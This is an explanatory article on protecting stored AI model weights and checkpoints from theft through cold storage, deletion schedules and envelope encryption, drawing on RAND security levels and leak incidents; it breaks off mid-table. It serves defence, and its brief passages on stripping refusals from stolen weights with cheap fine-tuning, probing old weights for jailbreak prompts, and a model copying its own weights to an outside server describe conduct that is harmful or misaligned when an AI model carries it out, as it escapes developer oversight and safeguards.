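# Cold storage and data minimisation for AI developers: protecting stored model checkpoints and data from theft

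## What AI developers store and how stored copies can be stolen

Cold storage and data minimisation both limit what a thief can take from an organisation's computers. Cold storage means keeping a file where running systems cannot read it, such as on tape in a vault or on a disk with no network connection, until someone completes a separate retrieval step. Data minimisation means holding less data, in fewer copies and for a shorter time. Both matter to AI developers because much of such a company's value is in a file that its staff copy often, and a thief who gets one copy has the whole file.

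That file contains the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a very long series of multiplications and additions, in which the weights are the multipliers. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the output improves. *Certified Safe (2024)*, a proposal for licensing advanced AI, describes the weights as essentially a single computer file and treats having that file as equivalent in practice to having trained the model. Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), an American research institute, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. RAND estimates that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

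### Weights, checkpoints and their sizes

Developers rarely say how large their models are, so a round number has to serve: one trillion weights. Engineers usually store each weight in 16 bits, which is 2 bytes. They can also round the weights off to 4 bits, half a byte, and the model then runs on fewer chips, usually with some loss of quality. The file sizes follow directly:

- at 16 bits: 10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes (TB)
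- at 4 bits: 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 0.5 TB

A checkpoint is a saved state of the model during or after training. It may hold the weights alone, but a checkpoint from which training can resume needs a good deal more. The adjustments in training are often too small to register in a 16-bit number, so the software keeps a second, more precise master copy of every weight, at 4 bytes each. The usual training methods also keep two running averages for every weight, one of the recent adjustments that the data called for and one of their squares, at another 4 bytes each. These extra numbers are the optimiser state. The sum is then:

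- resumable checkpoint: 10¹² × (2 + 4 + 4 + 4) bytes = 14 TB

The 14 TB figure is typical, but some training recipes store the averages more compactly. Six-sevenths of a resumable checkpoint is mainly useful for resuming the same training run exactly where it stopped. A thief who only wants the model can discard that part and keep 2 TB, or round the weights to lower precision and keep half a terabyte. For a security team, every full checkpoint from late in training therefore counts as a copy of the model, even if the engineers who saved it think of it as a backup in case of a crash.

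RAND considers the size of the weights an advantage for the defender, because terabytes are harder to copy or send out unnoticed than a few pages of text. Limits on outgoing data exploit this. The advantage is smaller against someone with physical access, because a 2 TB drive fits in a pocket and one large hard disk can hold the 14 TB checkpoint.

### Why stolen weights come without the developer's safeguards

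When customers use a model through the developer's website or programming interface, the developer can check who they are, screen requests and answers with separate filtering software, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. These protections run on the developer's servers, so they do not apply when a thief runs stolen weights on other machines.

Other protections are copied along with the file. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and that training changes the weights, so a stolen model will at first refuse what the original refused. *AI Security Priorities (2026)*, a research agenda for the field, notes that many of the safeguards in deployed systems are built into the weights this way. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals by training the model a little further on examples of compliance. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity (2024)* describes how cheap techniques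 such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model, do this while leaving general ability intact. According to the paper, no known method of safety training could withstand such techniques in 2024, and attackers would probably find new ones to defeat any method that did. A thief who steals a checkpoint saved before safety training can skip this step, because the model has no trained refusals to remove.

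According to RAND, a thief also needs the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the plan of which number multiplies which. Neither is much of a barrier to a capable attacker. Holding the trillion-weight model takes 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each at 16 bits per weight, or seven at 4 bits, and running it takes some additional working memory. Most hobbyists could not obtain that much hardware, but a company, a well-funded criminal group or a state easily could. RAND judges the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because many people need to know it and an engineer can memorise it; an attacker may also be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* supports this judgement, reporting complaints from former staff that anybody who could open OpenAI's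 code could see the technical details behind many of its projects.

### The life of a stored copy

The trillion-weight model is a convenient example to follow from training to retirement. Details differ between developers, but the general course is much the same.

During training, the weights are spread across the memory of thousands of chips. Chips fail, and without a saved state the developer would lose all the work since the start, so the training software regularly writes a 14 TB checkpoint to fast storage. Engineers need immediate access to the newest one or two. They go back to older ones only to restart a run from a point before it went wrong, or when researchers want to study how the model changed as it learned.

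At the end of the run the developer can discard the optimiser state, which leaves a 2 TB file that several teams then copy. Research teams train their copies further, one to follow instructions and another to write software, and each of these branches saves its own checkpoints. Researchers who study the model's inner workings need copies whose weights they can read directly. Testers who look for dangerous abilities also need a copy, and may ask for one with no trained refusals, which is the version a thief would most want. To prepare the model for customers, production engineers often round off the weights. They send the result to every data centre that will serve the model, some of which may belong to cloud companies. Inside each data centre, every group of chips that answers requests loads its own full set of weights.

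The developer keeps backups of the master file, preferably in another building. Some years later, it retires the model and deletes the production copies, but it usually keeps the master file and backups. Any copy that a research team left on its own disks and forgot may also remain.

Hot storage is storage from which running systems can read at once. The table sorts the copies by whether they have to be there.

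| Copy | Size | Who needs it | Hot or cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest training checkpoints | 14 TB each | The training cluster, after any failure | Hot |
| Older training checkpoints | 14 TB each | Engineers and researchers, rarely | Could be cold |
| Research copies | 2 TB; up to 14 TB for a branch in full training | Research teams, daily while a project lasts | Hot, then could be cold |
| Evaluation copies | 0.5 to 2 TB | Testers, for the length of the tests | Hot, then could be cold |
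| Production copies | 0.5 to 2 TB per group of chips | Servers, constantly | Hot |
| Backups | 2 or 14 TB | Nobody, unless other copies fail | Could be cold |
| Retired model | 2 TB | Occasional researchers | Could be cold |

A developer has to keep some copies of a model in hot storage as long as the model is on sale, but it can limit how many other copies the same intruder could reach. RAND also observes that most people who use the weights don't need to read the file freely, because they only need to send the model requests and get results back, which they can do through an interface that resists copying. This suggests that a fair number of research and evaluation copies exist for convenience.

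### Stored copies, running copies and imitation

Cold storage protects files at rest, but a thief can also get at a model in ways that cold storage does not affect.

One way to steal weights is to take them from a machine that is using them. The chips must hold the weights in a form they can calculate with to answer a request, so an attacker who controls a production server may be able to read them from its memory, even if the backups are well protected. Side-channel attacks are another method, and they recover secrets from physical traces such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions. RAND interviewed 32 experts for its study, and their opinions on side channels were among the most varied.

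Another route is imitation through the public interface. In distillation, an attacker poses as an ordinary customer, sends the model many requests, and trains a new model on the answers. In model extraction, a related attack, the attacker uses the outputs to estimate the model's own weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance (2024)* lists these attacks separately from the exfiltration of weights, meaning their unauthorised removal from the developer's control. It names logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token, as one source of leakage. In September 2026, three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, warned that six China-based AI companies had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). None of those campaigns required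 a stored file, so moving spare checkpoints offline does not block this route.

*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* lists a model copying its own weights to an outside server as one way weights might get out. Storage affects this risk because a model running on the developer's network might reach files in hot storage on that network, but it could not read a disconnected disk.

### Security levels and the weakest copy

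How much protection a stored copy needs depends on who wants it. RAND sorts attacking operations into five categories, according to their funding, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access to the target. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each as the protection that a developer needs against the matching category:

- **SL1** should stop amateurs.
- **SL2** should stop professional hackers who act alone or opportunistically and take what is easy.
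- **SL3** should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, a mixed group in which RAND also puts terrorists and disgruntled employees.
- **SL4** should stop the ordinary operations of leading state intelligence agencies and organisations of similar ability.
- **SL5** should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

Each category of attacker on the scale has all the abilities of the categories before it. RAND acknowledges that the scale is a simplification, because real attackers vary along several dimensions at once and the levels mark points on a continuum. The storage measures for each level are covered later, with the standards and laws.

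To work out what each level has to withstand, RAND listed 38 attack methods in nine groups, ranging from stolen passwords to bribery, supply-chain compromise and armed break-in. It then asked its experts how feasible each method would be for each category of attacker. Eight appeared infeasible for the lower three categories but feasible for one or both of the upper two. RAND's main conclusion is that defending well against one kind of attack gives no protection against the others.

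RAND describes a group of attacks that bypass the main security system altogether, through faulty configuration, weaker alternative ways of logging in, or additional, less secure copies of sensitive data. A copy of a model on a researcher's workstation contains the same weights as the copy in the vault and runs just as well, so a thief who can take it doesn't have to defeat the developer's best defence. A developer with an SL4 vault and a forgotten SL2 copy therefore has, for practical purposes, a model protected at SL2.

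A little arithmetic shows how this adds up. Suppose copy *i* has a chance *pᵢ* of theft in a given year, and suppose that thefts are independent of one another. The chance that the developer loses at least one copy is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If a developer has one stored copy with a 1% chance of being stolen and adds a careless copy with a 20% chance, the chance that at least one is stolen rises to 20.8%. Protecting the first copy perfectly would lower that only to 20%. Having many copies can create a similar risk even if each is fairly secure, since ten copies at 2% each give a total of 18.3%. These probabilities are invented for illustration, and they are treated as independent, which is unrealistic because copies often share an administrator or a login system and so tend to be stolen together. The developer can still reduce the total risk by protecting the most vulnerable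 copies better or by not keeping them. Not keeping them is usually cheaper, though it can make research harder.

### The public record of leaks and thefts

RAND reported in 2024 that at least one leading model of its day, and perhaps a second, had leaked irreversibly. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them on a file-sharing network. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral, with performance approaching GPT-4's, appeared online. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and attributed it to an employee of a customer with early access. As far as anyone knows, neither leak involved a break-in at the developer. Both started from copies that the developer had given to outsiders, so more secure storage at the developer would not have prevented them.

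Once a model's weights are circulating freely, as LLaMA's were after the leak, the developer gains nothing by guarding its own copies against theft. The same is true when a developer publishes weights on purpose, as many now do, and RAND excludes published models from its study for that reason. Keeping weights in cold storage is therefore useful against theft only if the developer means to keep them private and they have not already leaked. Training data, user records and unpublished research may still need protection after the weights are public.

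None of the break-ins described below is a confirmed theft of a closed model's weights. Such a theft would carry much the same risks as publishing the weights, except that the developer would have had no chance to take the precautions that can come before a planned release.

The closest case is the breach at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered unauthorised use of its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the company at first had no evidence of access to customers' models. On 9 November, Fireworks revised its account, saying the intruder had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). David describes the incomplete models as incomplete model weights.

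Neither account establishes that the intruder copied the weights out, or whose they were, so this is not a confirmed theft of a closed model. Fireworks sells access mainly to open models, so some of the files may already have been public, although a customer's own adapted version would not be. The weights were also described as incomplete. Developers commonly split a large model across many files, and the model will not normally run if whole layers are missing. The intruder may not have been after the weights. Fireworks linked the early-October breach to a criminal group that resells stolen access to language models, and reselling access depends more on passwords and keys than on weights.

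In a second incident, on 24 October, the intruder got in through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Files on a development machine in another company's data centre are an example of the less secure copies on RAND's list. Researchers from the security company Wiz had warned of the general problem two years earlier. They uploaded malicious models to three hosting services, Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, broke through the software barriers between customers, and reached other customers' private models and datasets (TechTarget, 2024, *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers*). The researchers were testing security, and the providers fixed the flaws. But a developer that stores a closed model with such a service depends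 on the service's defences as well as its own.

Intruders also got into the systems of leading AI developers in 2026. In October, a start-up named Cathedral entered Anthropic's systems through flaws in third-party business software. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's AI agents needed less than 12 hours to get in, after its human researchers had failed for several days. The agents reached salary information, meeting transcripts and internal messages, but Anthropic said that they did not reach source code or weights. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) compares this with two events at OpenAI. Outside researchers reached the internal code repository in July, and an engineer accused of planting a recording device was arrested in October. The article notes that none of the three incidents reached a model, and its explanation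 is that these companies guard their models heavily but protect their office software no better than other companies do.

That may be right, but the evidence for it is thin. The assurance about Anthropic's weights comes from Anthropic, and Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, so the episode is a poor test of how far a hostile intruder could have gone. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the great majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The attackers whom SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop are the least likely to appear in a public record, so the lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that they don't already hold a copy.

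## Keeping fewer checkpoints and fewer copies

A developer may never learn whether an intruder has been in its systems, but it can limit what an intruder could find by storing fewer kinds of item, keeping fewer copies of each, or keeping them for a shorter time. For example, a research team might delete the optimiser state after a training run, share one copy of the model instead of having one per person, and delete that copy when the project ends.

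Access control differs from minimisation because it restricts who may reach a file but leaves the file in place. It fails once an attacker obtains a working permission, perhaps by stealing a password or bribing the person who has it. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people at a developer who can reach the weights to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Whichever number a developer chooses, it could still have forty copies of the model on its disks. Moving a copy into a vault isn't minimisation either, because the copy still exists. An attacker with every permission still can't steal a deleted copy, but deletion doesn't protect the copies that remain.

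### Forgotten backups at Microsoft

In July 2020, Microsoft's AI research division put a link on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that readers could download some image-recognition models from Microsoft's cloud storage. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a string of characters that gives anyone who has the link whatever access the token's creator chose. The creator could have limited access to the model files, but the token opened the entire storage account, which held another 38 TB of private data, according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* (2023). The exposed data included old backups but, as far as anyone has reported, no secret weights.

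The private data included backups of two people's workstations, and Microsoft (2023) confirmed that both people had left the company. Wiz found that the backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. The link also let visitors change and delete files. The published models were in a format that can run code when someone loads it, so an attacker could have planted malicious code in them for other researchers to download.

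Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later, after it had been public for almost three years. Microsoft said the link had exposed no customer data, and neither company reported that anyone else had used it. This is only mildly reassuring, because Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, records the use of such links only if an administrator has switched on logging for the storage account.

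The original mistake was in access control, and several safeguards against it failed. The link was set to expire in October 2021, but the day after it lapsed someone extended it to October 2051. Administrators had no list of such links to check, because a user's browser creates them without leaving a record in Azure, and the storage account still looked private. Microsoft's scanner detected the link, but the finding was marked as a false alarm. Even with these failures, the link would have exposed much less if Microsoft had deleted the two backups some time after their owners left. Wiz also recommends keeping anything a company shares with outsiders in a separate storage account, which would have had a similar effect without any deletion.

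### From inventory to deletion

A developer can't delete copies that it doesn't know about, so minimisation starts with an inventory. For each copy of a model, the inventory should record the location, the size, the date and the file it was made from. It should also cover copies held by cloud companies and customers, because the LLaMA and Mistral leaks both began with outsiders' copies. RAND recommends monitoring copies of the weights across the network from SL2 upwards, and gathering them into a small number of controlled systems, which it calls a prerequisite for many other protections. In a later report on protecting research insights, RAND notes that weights can be centralised more practically than know-how, which is spread around the organisation.

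Each copy needs a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date. The owner should be a person, since a team is unlikely to notice that a file is its responsibility. When that person leaves the company, somebody has to take over the files or delete them. A purpose such as "biology tests on the March version" makes it obvious when the copy is no longer needed, whereas "may be useful later" would justify keeping everything.

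The expiry date matters most because the storage system then deletes forgotten copies automatically instead of keeping them for ever, and anyone who still wants a copy has to ask. As the Microsoft link shows, this can fail if renewal is easy and has no upper limit, because people will pick a distant date to avoid being bothered again. Microsoft now advises a lifetime of an hour or less for SAS links. Weights need longer than that, but their lifetimes could also be capped, for instance by limiting each renewal to 90 days and requiring a second person's agreement after the first.

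When the date arrives, the system deletes the copy and logs the deletion. M3AAWG's *AI Model Lifecycle Security Best Common Practices* (2025), guidance from an industry group that combats spam and other online abuse, recommends logging deletions and giving weights clear version numbers. It also recommends erasing outdated versions, on the grounds that old weights, like old software, may contain vulnerabilities. That reasoning applies better to a model that is still answering requests than to a file that nobody runs. The guidance uses "should" for this advice, a word it defines as allowing exceptions for good reason.

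Finally, the developer has to search for copies that were never in the inventory or that still exist after their entry was removed. RAND's examples include checkpoints left over from training and a researcher's copy that was only meant to be temporary. According to *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, weights are sometimes still kept on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected developers to confine them increasingly to data centres. A search can look for very large files, file formats that training software uses, and links that open a storage account to the public. Someone also has to follow up the results, the step at which Microsoft's search failed.

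### Does deleting copies reduce the risk?

The case for deletion rests on four premises:

1. Every extra copy gives a thief another way in.
2. Many copies sit unused once they have served their first purpose.
3. Deleting a copy reliably gets rid of it.
4. The developer loses little by deleting it.

There is good evidence from outside AI that extra copies give thieves more ways in. RAND mentions a laptop with records on 17.5 million people, stolen from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and backups of Uber's user data, which attackers reached in an environment less secure than the main system. It is harder to say how much risk each copy adds. If each copy had a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts were independent, the formula in the previous section would put the chance of losing at least one at about 3% with three copies (1 − 0.99³) and about 18% with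 twenty (1 − 0.99²⁰). Deleting seventeen of the twenty would then remove more than four-fifths of the risk.

Independence is the weak point of this calculation. Suppose now that one administrator account can open every copy and that stealing its password is the only realistic attack. If the chance of that is 1% a year, the developer has a 1% chance of losing the model whether it keeps three copies or twenty, and deleting seventeen achieves nothing. Most real systems are somewhere in between. If *q* is the chance that a thief gets in by the shared route, *r* the chance that one gets in by a copy's own route, and *n* the number of copies, the total is

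1 − (1 − q)(1 − r)ⁿ.

The table keeps the risk to any single copy at about 1% and changes only how much of it comes from the shared account.

| Source of the 1% risk to each copy | 3 copies | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy's own weaknesses | 3.0% | 18.2% |
| Half from each (q = r = 0.5%) | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| The shared account only | 1.0% | 1.0% |

In practice, an account that opens everything attracts attackers and probably raises the risk to every copy above 1%, so the bottom row does not show that a shared account is safer. The table suggests that a developer with such an account should deal with it before spending much effort on deletion. RAND singles out a version of this problem, the "break glass" access that some administrators and legal staff have for emergencies. This access can include every encryption key, and RAND worries that some of the departments that have it are easier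 to attack.

The copies that are easiest to delete are usually the best protected, because they are in the inventory and in a controlled store. In an invented example, a developer has twenty such copies, each with a 1% chance of being stolen, and one stray copy on a workstation with a 20% chance. The chance that at least one is stolen is 34.6%. Deleting seventeen of the controlled copies reduces it to 22.4%, while finding and deleting the stray reduces it to 18.2%. The comparison holds whenever the stray is much less secure than the rest, which is a reason to put more effort into searching for strays than into tidying the main store.

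Developers don't generally publish how often anyone reopens an old checkpoint, so each developer has to measure how many of its own copies sit unused. Storage systems can record when a file was last read, but backup software and virus scanners also read files, so an abandoned copy may appear to be in use. A long period without use doesn't prove that a copy is useless either, since a backup is needed only if the original is lost or damaged. A better test of whether to keep a copy is whether the developer could replace it if the need arose, which also largely determines what the developer would lose by deleting it.

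Deleted data can remain on a company's systems. On an ordinary disk, deleting a file removes its entry from the index but leaves the data in place until new data overwrite them. Cloud services can keep deleted files for a recovery period. Backup systems hold earlier versions, and a snapshot preserves every file that was on a disk at one moment. So if a test team deletes an evaluation copy after 30 days and the backup system keeps each nightly backup for 90, the model remains on the company's systems for up to 120 days. RAND also notes several cases of companies that threw away hard drives without properly destroying the data. If the developer encrypted the copies beforehand, destroying the encryption key can make them unreadable, including any that nobody can find. The next section covers that method.

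These recovery periods protect the developer against mistakes, failed disks and intruders who delete files out of spite or for ransom. The Microsoft link would have allowed that kind of deletion. Shortening the periods makes accidents harder to recover from. One compromise is a short recovery period for spare copies, which the developer could replace, and a long one for the master file.

The harm from deleting a file depends mainly on how hard it is to replace. Production engineers can quickly make another rounded-off copy from the master. Replacing the master itself would mean repeating the training, which costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so keeping a few copies of it is worth the added risk of theft. Suppose that each copy has a 2% chance per year of being destroyed by fire, failure or error, again independently. The chance of losing the model entirely is then 2% with one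 copy, 0.04% with two and 0.0008% with three. A fourth copy would reduce that chance by almost nothing, but at the earlier rate of 1% it would raise the risk of theft by nearly a percentage point. Three copies in separate places is therefore a reasonable number.

### A retention schedule for the trillion-weight model

Training checkpoints offer the largest savings in storage. Suppose that the training software saves a resumable checkpoint of the trillion-weight model every hour and the developer keeps each one for 90 days. After 90 days it has

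- 24 × 90 = 2,160 files
- 2,160 × 14 TB = 30,240 TB, or about 30 petabytes (PB).

An alternative is to keep only the three newest checkpoints in full, plus one weights-only checkpoint for each week of training. Ninety days of training would leave 13 weights-only checkpoints, counting one for the last partial week.

| Schedule | Files | Total size |
|---|---|---|
| Every hourly checkpoint for 90 days | 2,160 | 30,240 TB |
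| Last 3 in full (3 × 14 TB) and 13 weekly snapshots (13 × 2 TB) | 16 | 68 TB |
| The same, plus 7 daily checkpoints in full (7 × 14 TB) | 23 | 166 TB |

The 16-file schedule needs about 1/445 of the space. To make a weekly snapshot, the software loads a full checkpoint, writes out the weights, checks that the new file loads correctly, and only then deletes the original. Researchers can no longer examine the model at every hour of training, but consecutive checkpoints are very similar, and a weekly series still shows the broad course of training. Some research needs more frequent checkpoints, and a later section covers it.

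Three hours of full checkpoints may be too few, however, because a faulty chip can corrupt the numbers for days before anyone notices. All three recent checkpoints would then contain the fault, and the engineers would have to go back to a weekly snapshot, which could be nearly a week older than the fault. The snapshot also lacks the optimiser state, so the software would have to rebuild its running averages, perhaps with some instability at first. If the run costs $90 million over 90 days, each lost day costs $1 million. With seven daily checkpoints kept in full, the engineers would lose only about a day of training from before the fault, provided they catch it within the week. This protection is probably worth the extra 98 TB, and the schedule would still take less than 1% of the original space.

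It is less clear how far either schedule reduces the chance of theft. The earlier formula counts separate ways in, so it greatly overstates the risk if all the files are in one store under one set of permissions. For 2,160 copies at 1% each, it gives a near-certain chance of theft. An intruder who gets into the store needs just one late checkpoint, and the shorter schedule still keeps several.

Keeping fewer checkpoints helps mostly in indirect ways. Backup systems and other data centres often duplicate whole stores, so a smaller store leads to fewer copies elsewhere. A smaller store is also easier to take offline. The 13 weekly snapshots fit on two large hard disks, whereas thirty petabytes would fill more than 2,000, and few developers would want to take that much offline. A thief who copied the smaller store would also get less of the record of how the model developed, which can be valuable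 to a rival.

### Copies that are hard to classify

Developers often need the checkpoint from before safety training more than any other, because each new round of training starts from it. It has no trained refusals, but deleting it gives limited protection because a thief can remove the refusals from the finished model with little further training. It makes more sense for a developer to keep this checkpoint in very few places and move it offline between training rounds than to destroy it. The developer should also delete any extra copies made for testers when the tests end.

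Rounded-off, or quantised, copies are the easiest to replace and among the easiest to steal. At 4 bits per weight, the trillion-weight model takes up 0.5 TB. Sending that over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 67 minutes, compared with nearly four and a half hours for the 2 TB version. Production engineers may make several quantised copies to see which works best and leave the rejected ones in storage. A developer loses almost nothing by deleting the rejected copies the day it chooses one.

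These copies are also hard to find with a common search method. M3AAWG asks developers to calculate a hash for each set of weights, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. A search program can compare hashes across the network and find every exact duplicate, but it will miss a copy that someone has rounded, trained a little further, compressed or split into different pieces. Rounding and light training leave most weights close to their old values, so the program can look for those copies by comparing a sample of weights with the master. That won't detect compressed or encrypted copies, for which file size may be the only clue.

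Developers fine-tune a model by training it further for a particular task, and the resulting variants multiply quickly. Fifty variants at 2 TB each take up 100 TB, and each is a complete model. LoRA, a fine-tuning method, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of numbers, which the developer can store alone. If each set is 1% of the model's size, fifty variants take 1 TB, plus 2 TB for one shared copy of the model. A thief who finds one of the small files can't run it without the original model. This doesn't work for variants in which training has changed all of the weights, and teams that need the best results may insist on those.

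A variant may also be sensitive because of its training data. M3AAWG recommends that weights inherit the classification of the most sensitive data in their training set, because a model can reproduce parts of that data. A model trained on a hospital's records could need protection long after its abilities have become ordinary.

Caches are temporary copies that software makes to work faster. A server may keep the weights on its local disk so that it can restart without fetching them again, and research software often saves any model it downloads in a hidden folder. Nobody decided to make these copies, so nobody is likely to register them or give them an owner. Developers can deal with this by setting rules for machines as well as for files, for example by having a server wipe its local disk whenever it switches to a different model, and by leaving cache folders out of backups.

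### How long an old model is worth stealing

A thief has little reason to steal a model if an equally good one is free to download, so a stored copy needs strong protection against theft only until roughly when a free model matches it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured this on its own index, which combines results from many tests. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

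For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The time between the two dates was the lag for that day. An open model could pass this test with a somewhat lower score if the difference was within the statistical uncertainty. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. The longer figure is probably the better guide here, since a thief who wants the best model available won't be satisfied with one that may be somewhat worse.

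Other estimates are similar, though there are some reasons to favour the high end. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, estimates that the gap on Epoch's index has been roughly three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. It also warns that such tests run models in simple standard set-ups, without the software tools that developers train them to use. Epoch acknowledges that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their makers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the lag is nearly twice what public tests show, which would turn four months into almost eight. Part of that difference may arise because the companies that host open models for these private tests sometimes run them badly.

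The lag also varies by field. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for hacking and other cyber abilities. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found four to seven months, down from six to ten. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. The theft of a new model would remove that time. A theft a year later would matter much less, especially since Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip match the leading models within a year. Few criminals would bother to steal a trillion-weight model and find seven data-centre chips to run it if an equally good model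 ran on one chip at home.

An old model can keep its value for longer than this. Epoch's comparison leaves out models that their developers never released, which may be well ahead of anything on sale. An attacker might also want an old model to practise on. Developers often build a new model with similar methods and data, or from the same weights, so a prompt that gets past the old model's refusals may also work on its successor. Someone with the old weights can test millions of prompts without the developer noticing. Private information in the weights also stays sensitive after a better model comes out. Finally, today's closed models would take longer to become obsolete if companies stopped giving away strong models or governments restricted such releases.

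For most models, then, the dangerous period runs from late in training until perhaps a year after release. Copies also multiply fastest during this period, which includes most of the 90-day schedule for hourly checkpoints. A developer that wants to reduce theft should therefore delete spare copies of its newest models within days or weeks, but need not hurry to destroy the last few copies of a model it retired years ago.

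## Encrypting stored weights and guarding the keys

Encryption scrambles a file using a key, a random number too large to guess, so a thief who steals an encrypted copy cannot use it without the key. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), government guidance for organisations that run AI systems, recommends encrypting stored weights and keeping the keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them. Encrypting the file is easier than deciding who can use the key and what should happen if somebody loses it.

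### Encrypting and opening one checkpoint

Developers usually encrypt large files with two keys, a method called envelope encryption. One key locks the file and the other locks the first key. For the finished trillion-weight model, a 2 TB file, the steps are:

1. The software generates a data key of 256 random bits (32 bytes), which it will use for this file only.
2. It cuts the file into chunks of, say, 64 megabytes, which makes 31,250 chunks, and encrypts each with the data key. It also calculates a 16-byte tag for each chunk, a kind of checksum that nobody can forge without the key.
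3. It sends the data key to the HSM. The HSM encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a master key that never leaves the device, and sends back the result.
4. It stores the wrapped data key with the encrypted file.
5. It erases the plain data key from memory and deletes the unencrypted file.

The file has to be encrypted in chunks because AES-GCM, a very common encryption method, can safely encrypt only about 69 gigabytes in one piece. Chunks also let many machines decrypt different parts at once. If each chunk's authentication tag covers the chunk's position and the total number of chunks, the software will notice when an intruder has altered, swapped or removed one. The tags together take up half a megabyte.

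To load the model, a server sends the wrapped key to the HSM and proves its identity. The HSM, or a key-management service in front of it, checks that the server has permission, logs the request, unwraps the data key and returns it. The server then checks and decrypts each chunk, passes the weights to the chips and erases the key. The master key never leaves the HSM, but an intruder who controls the server while it holds the data key can copy the data key. Each checkpoint has its own data key, so this would expose only that checkpoint.

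If one processor core encrypts 2 gigabytes a second, encrypting the whole file takes about 17 minutes on one core or 16 seconds on 64.

Envelope encryption lets a developer protect 2 TB of weights by protecting a 32-byte key, which fits inside a tamper-resistant device. The new danger is that a limit on outgoing data that would stop terabytes will not stop a key short enough to write on a scrap of paper. A thief also needs the encrypted file, so the size of the weights remains an obstacle. A developer can lose that advantage by assuming that encrypted copies are safe anywhere and letting them spread to poorly guarded places.

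### Who can use the key

RAND expects only a few capable states to be able to break a foundational encryption scheme. Other attackers try to get the key instead, and it is often left exposed. According to one count that RAND cites, 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub contain an unprotected secret such as a password or a key.

An HSM prevents this kind of carelessness with the master key, because nobody can copy the key out of it. But a thief who takes over an account with permission to use the master key doesn't need a copy, because the HSM will unwrap data keys for him. The protection therefore depends on which people and accounts can make the HSM unwrap data keys, and there are three common ways to arrange this.

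The simplest arrangement is to keep the key in the same cloud account as the file. Many developers have this arrangement without choosing it, because cloud companies generally encrypt stored files by default and manage the keys for the customer. It protects against someone who steals a disk from the data centre or buys a discarded one. It would not stop someone who takes over the account, and would not have helped with the Microsoft link described earlier, because the storage service automatically decrypts files for any request it accepts.

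A developer can instead put the key under a separate administrator, in an account that the storage staff can't open. A thief who steals the storage administrator's password then gets only encrypted data. To protect against leaked links too, the developer has to encrypt the file before uploading it, as in the steps above, so that the storage service never has the key. The separation fails if both accounts rely on the same login system, or if one senior administrator can reset both passwords, because a single theft then gives access to both the data and the key. The emergency "break glass" access that worries RAND often bypasses the separation in this way.

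The strictest arrangement is to split the key among *n* people so that any *k* of them must cooperate to use it. The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, treats the key as a number *s* and hides it in a formula with random coefficients:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

The first holder receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on. With *k* = 2 the formula is a straight line, and the secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis. If the secret is 7 and the random slope is 3, the first three shares are 10, 13 and 16. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and read off 7, but a holder with only one point could draw a line that crosses the axis at any height. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, which ensures that fewer than *k* shares reveal nothing about the key.

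| Thief | Key in the same account | Separate administrator | Key split, 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steals a disk or finds a discarded one | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
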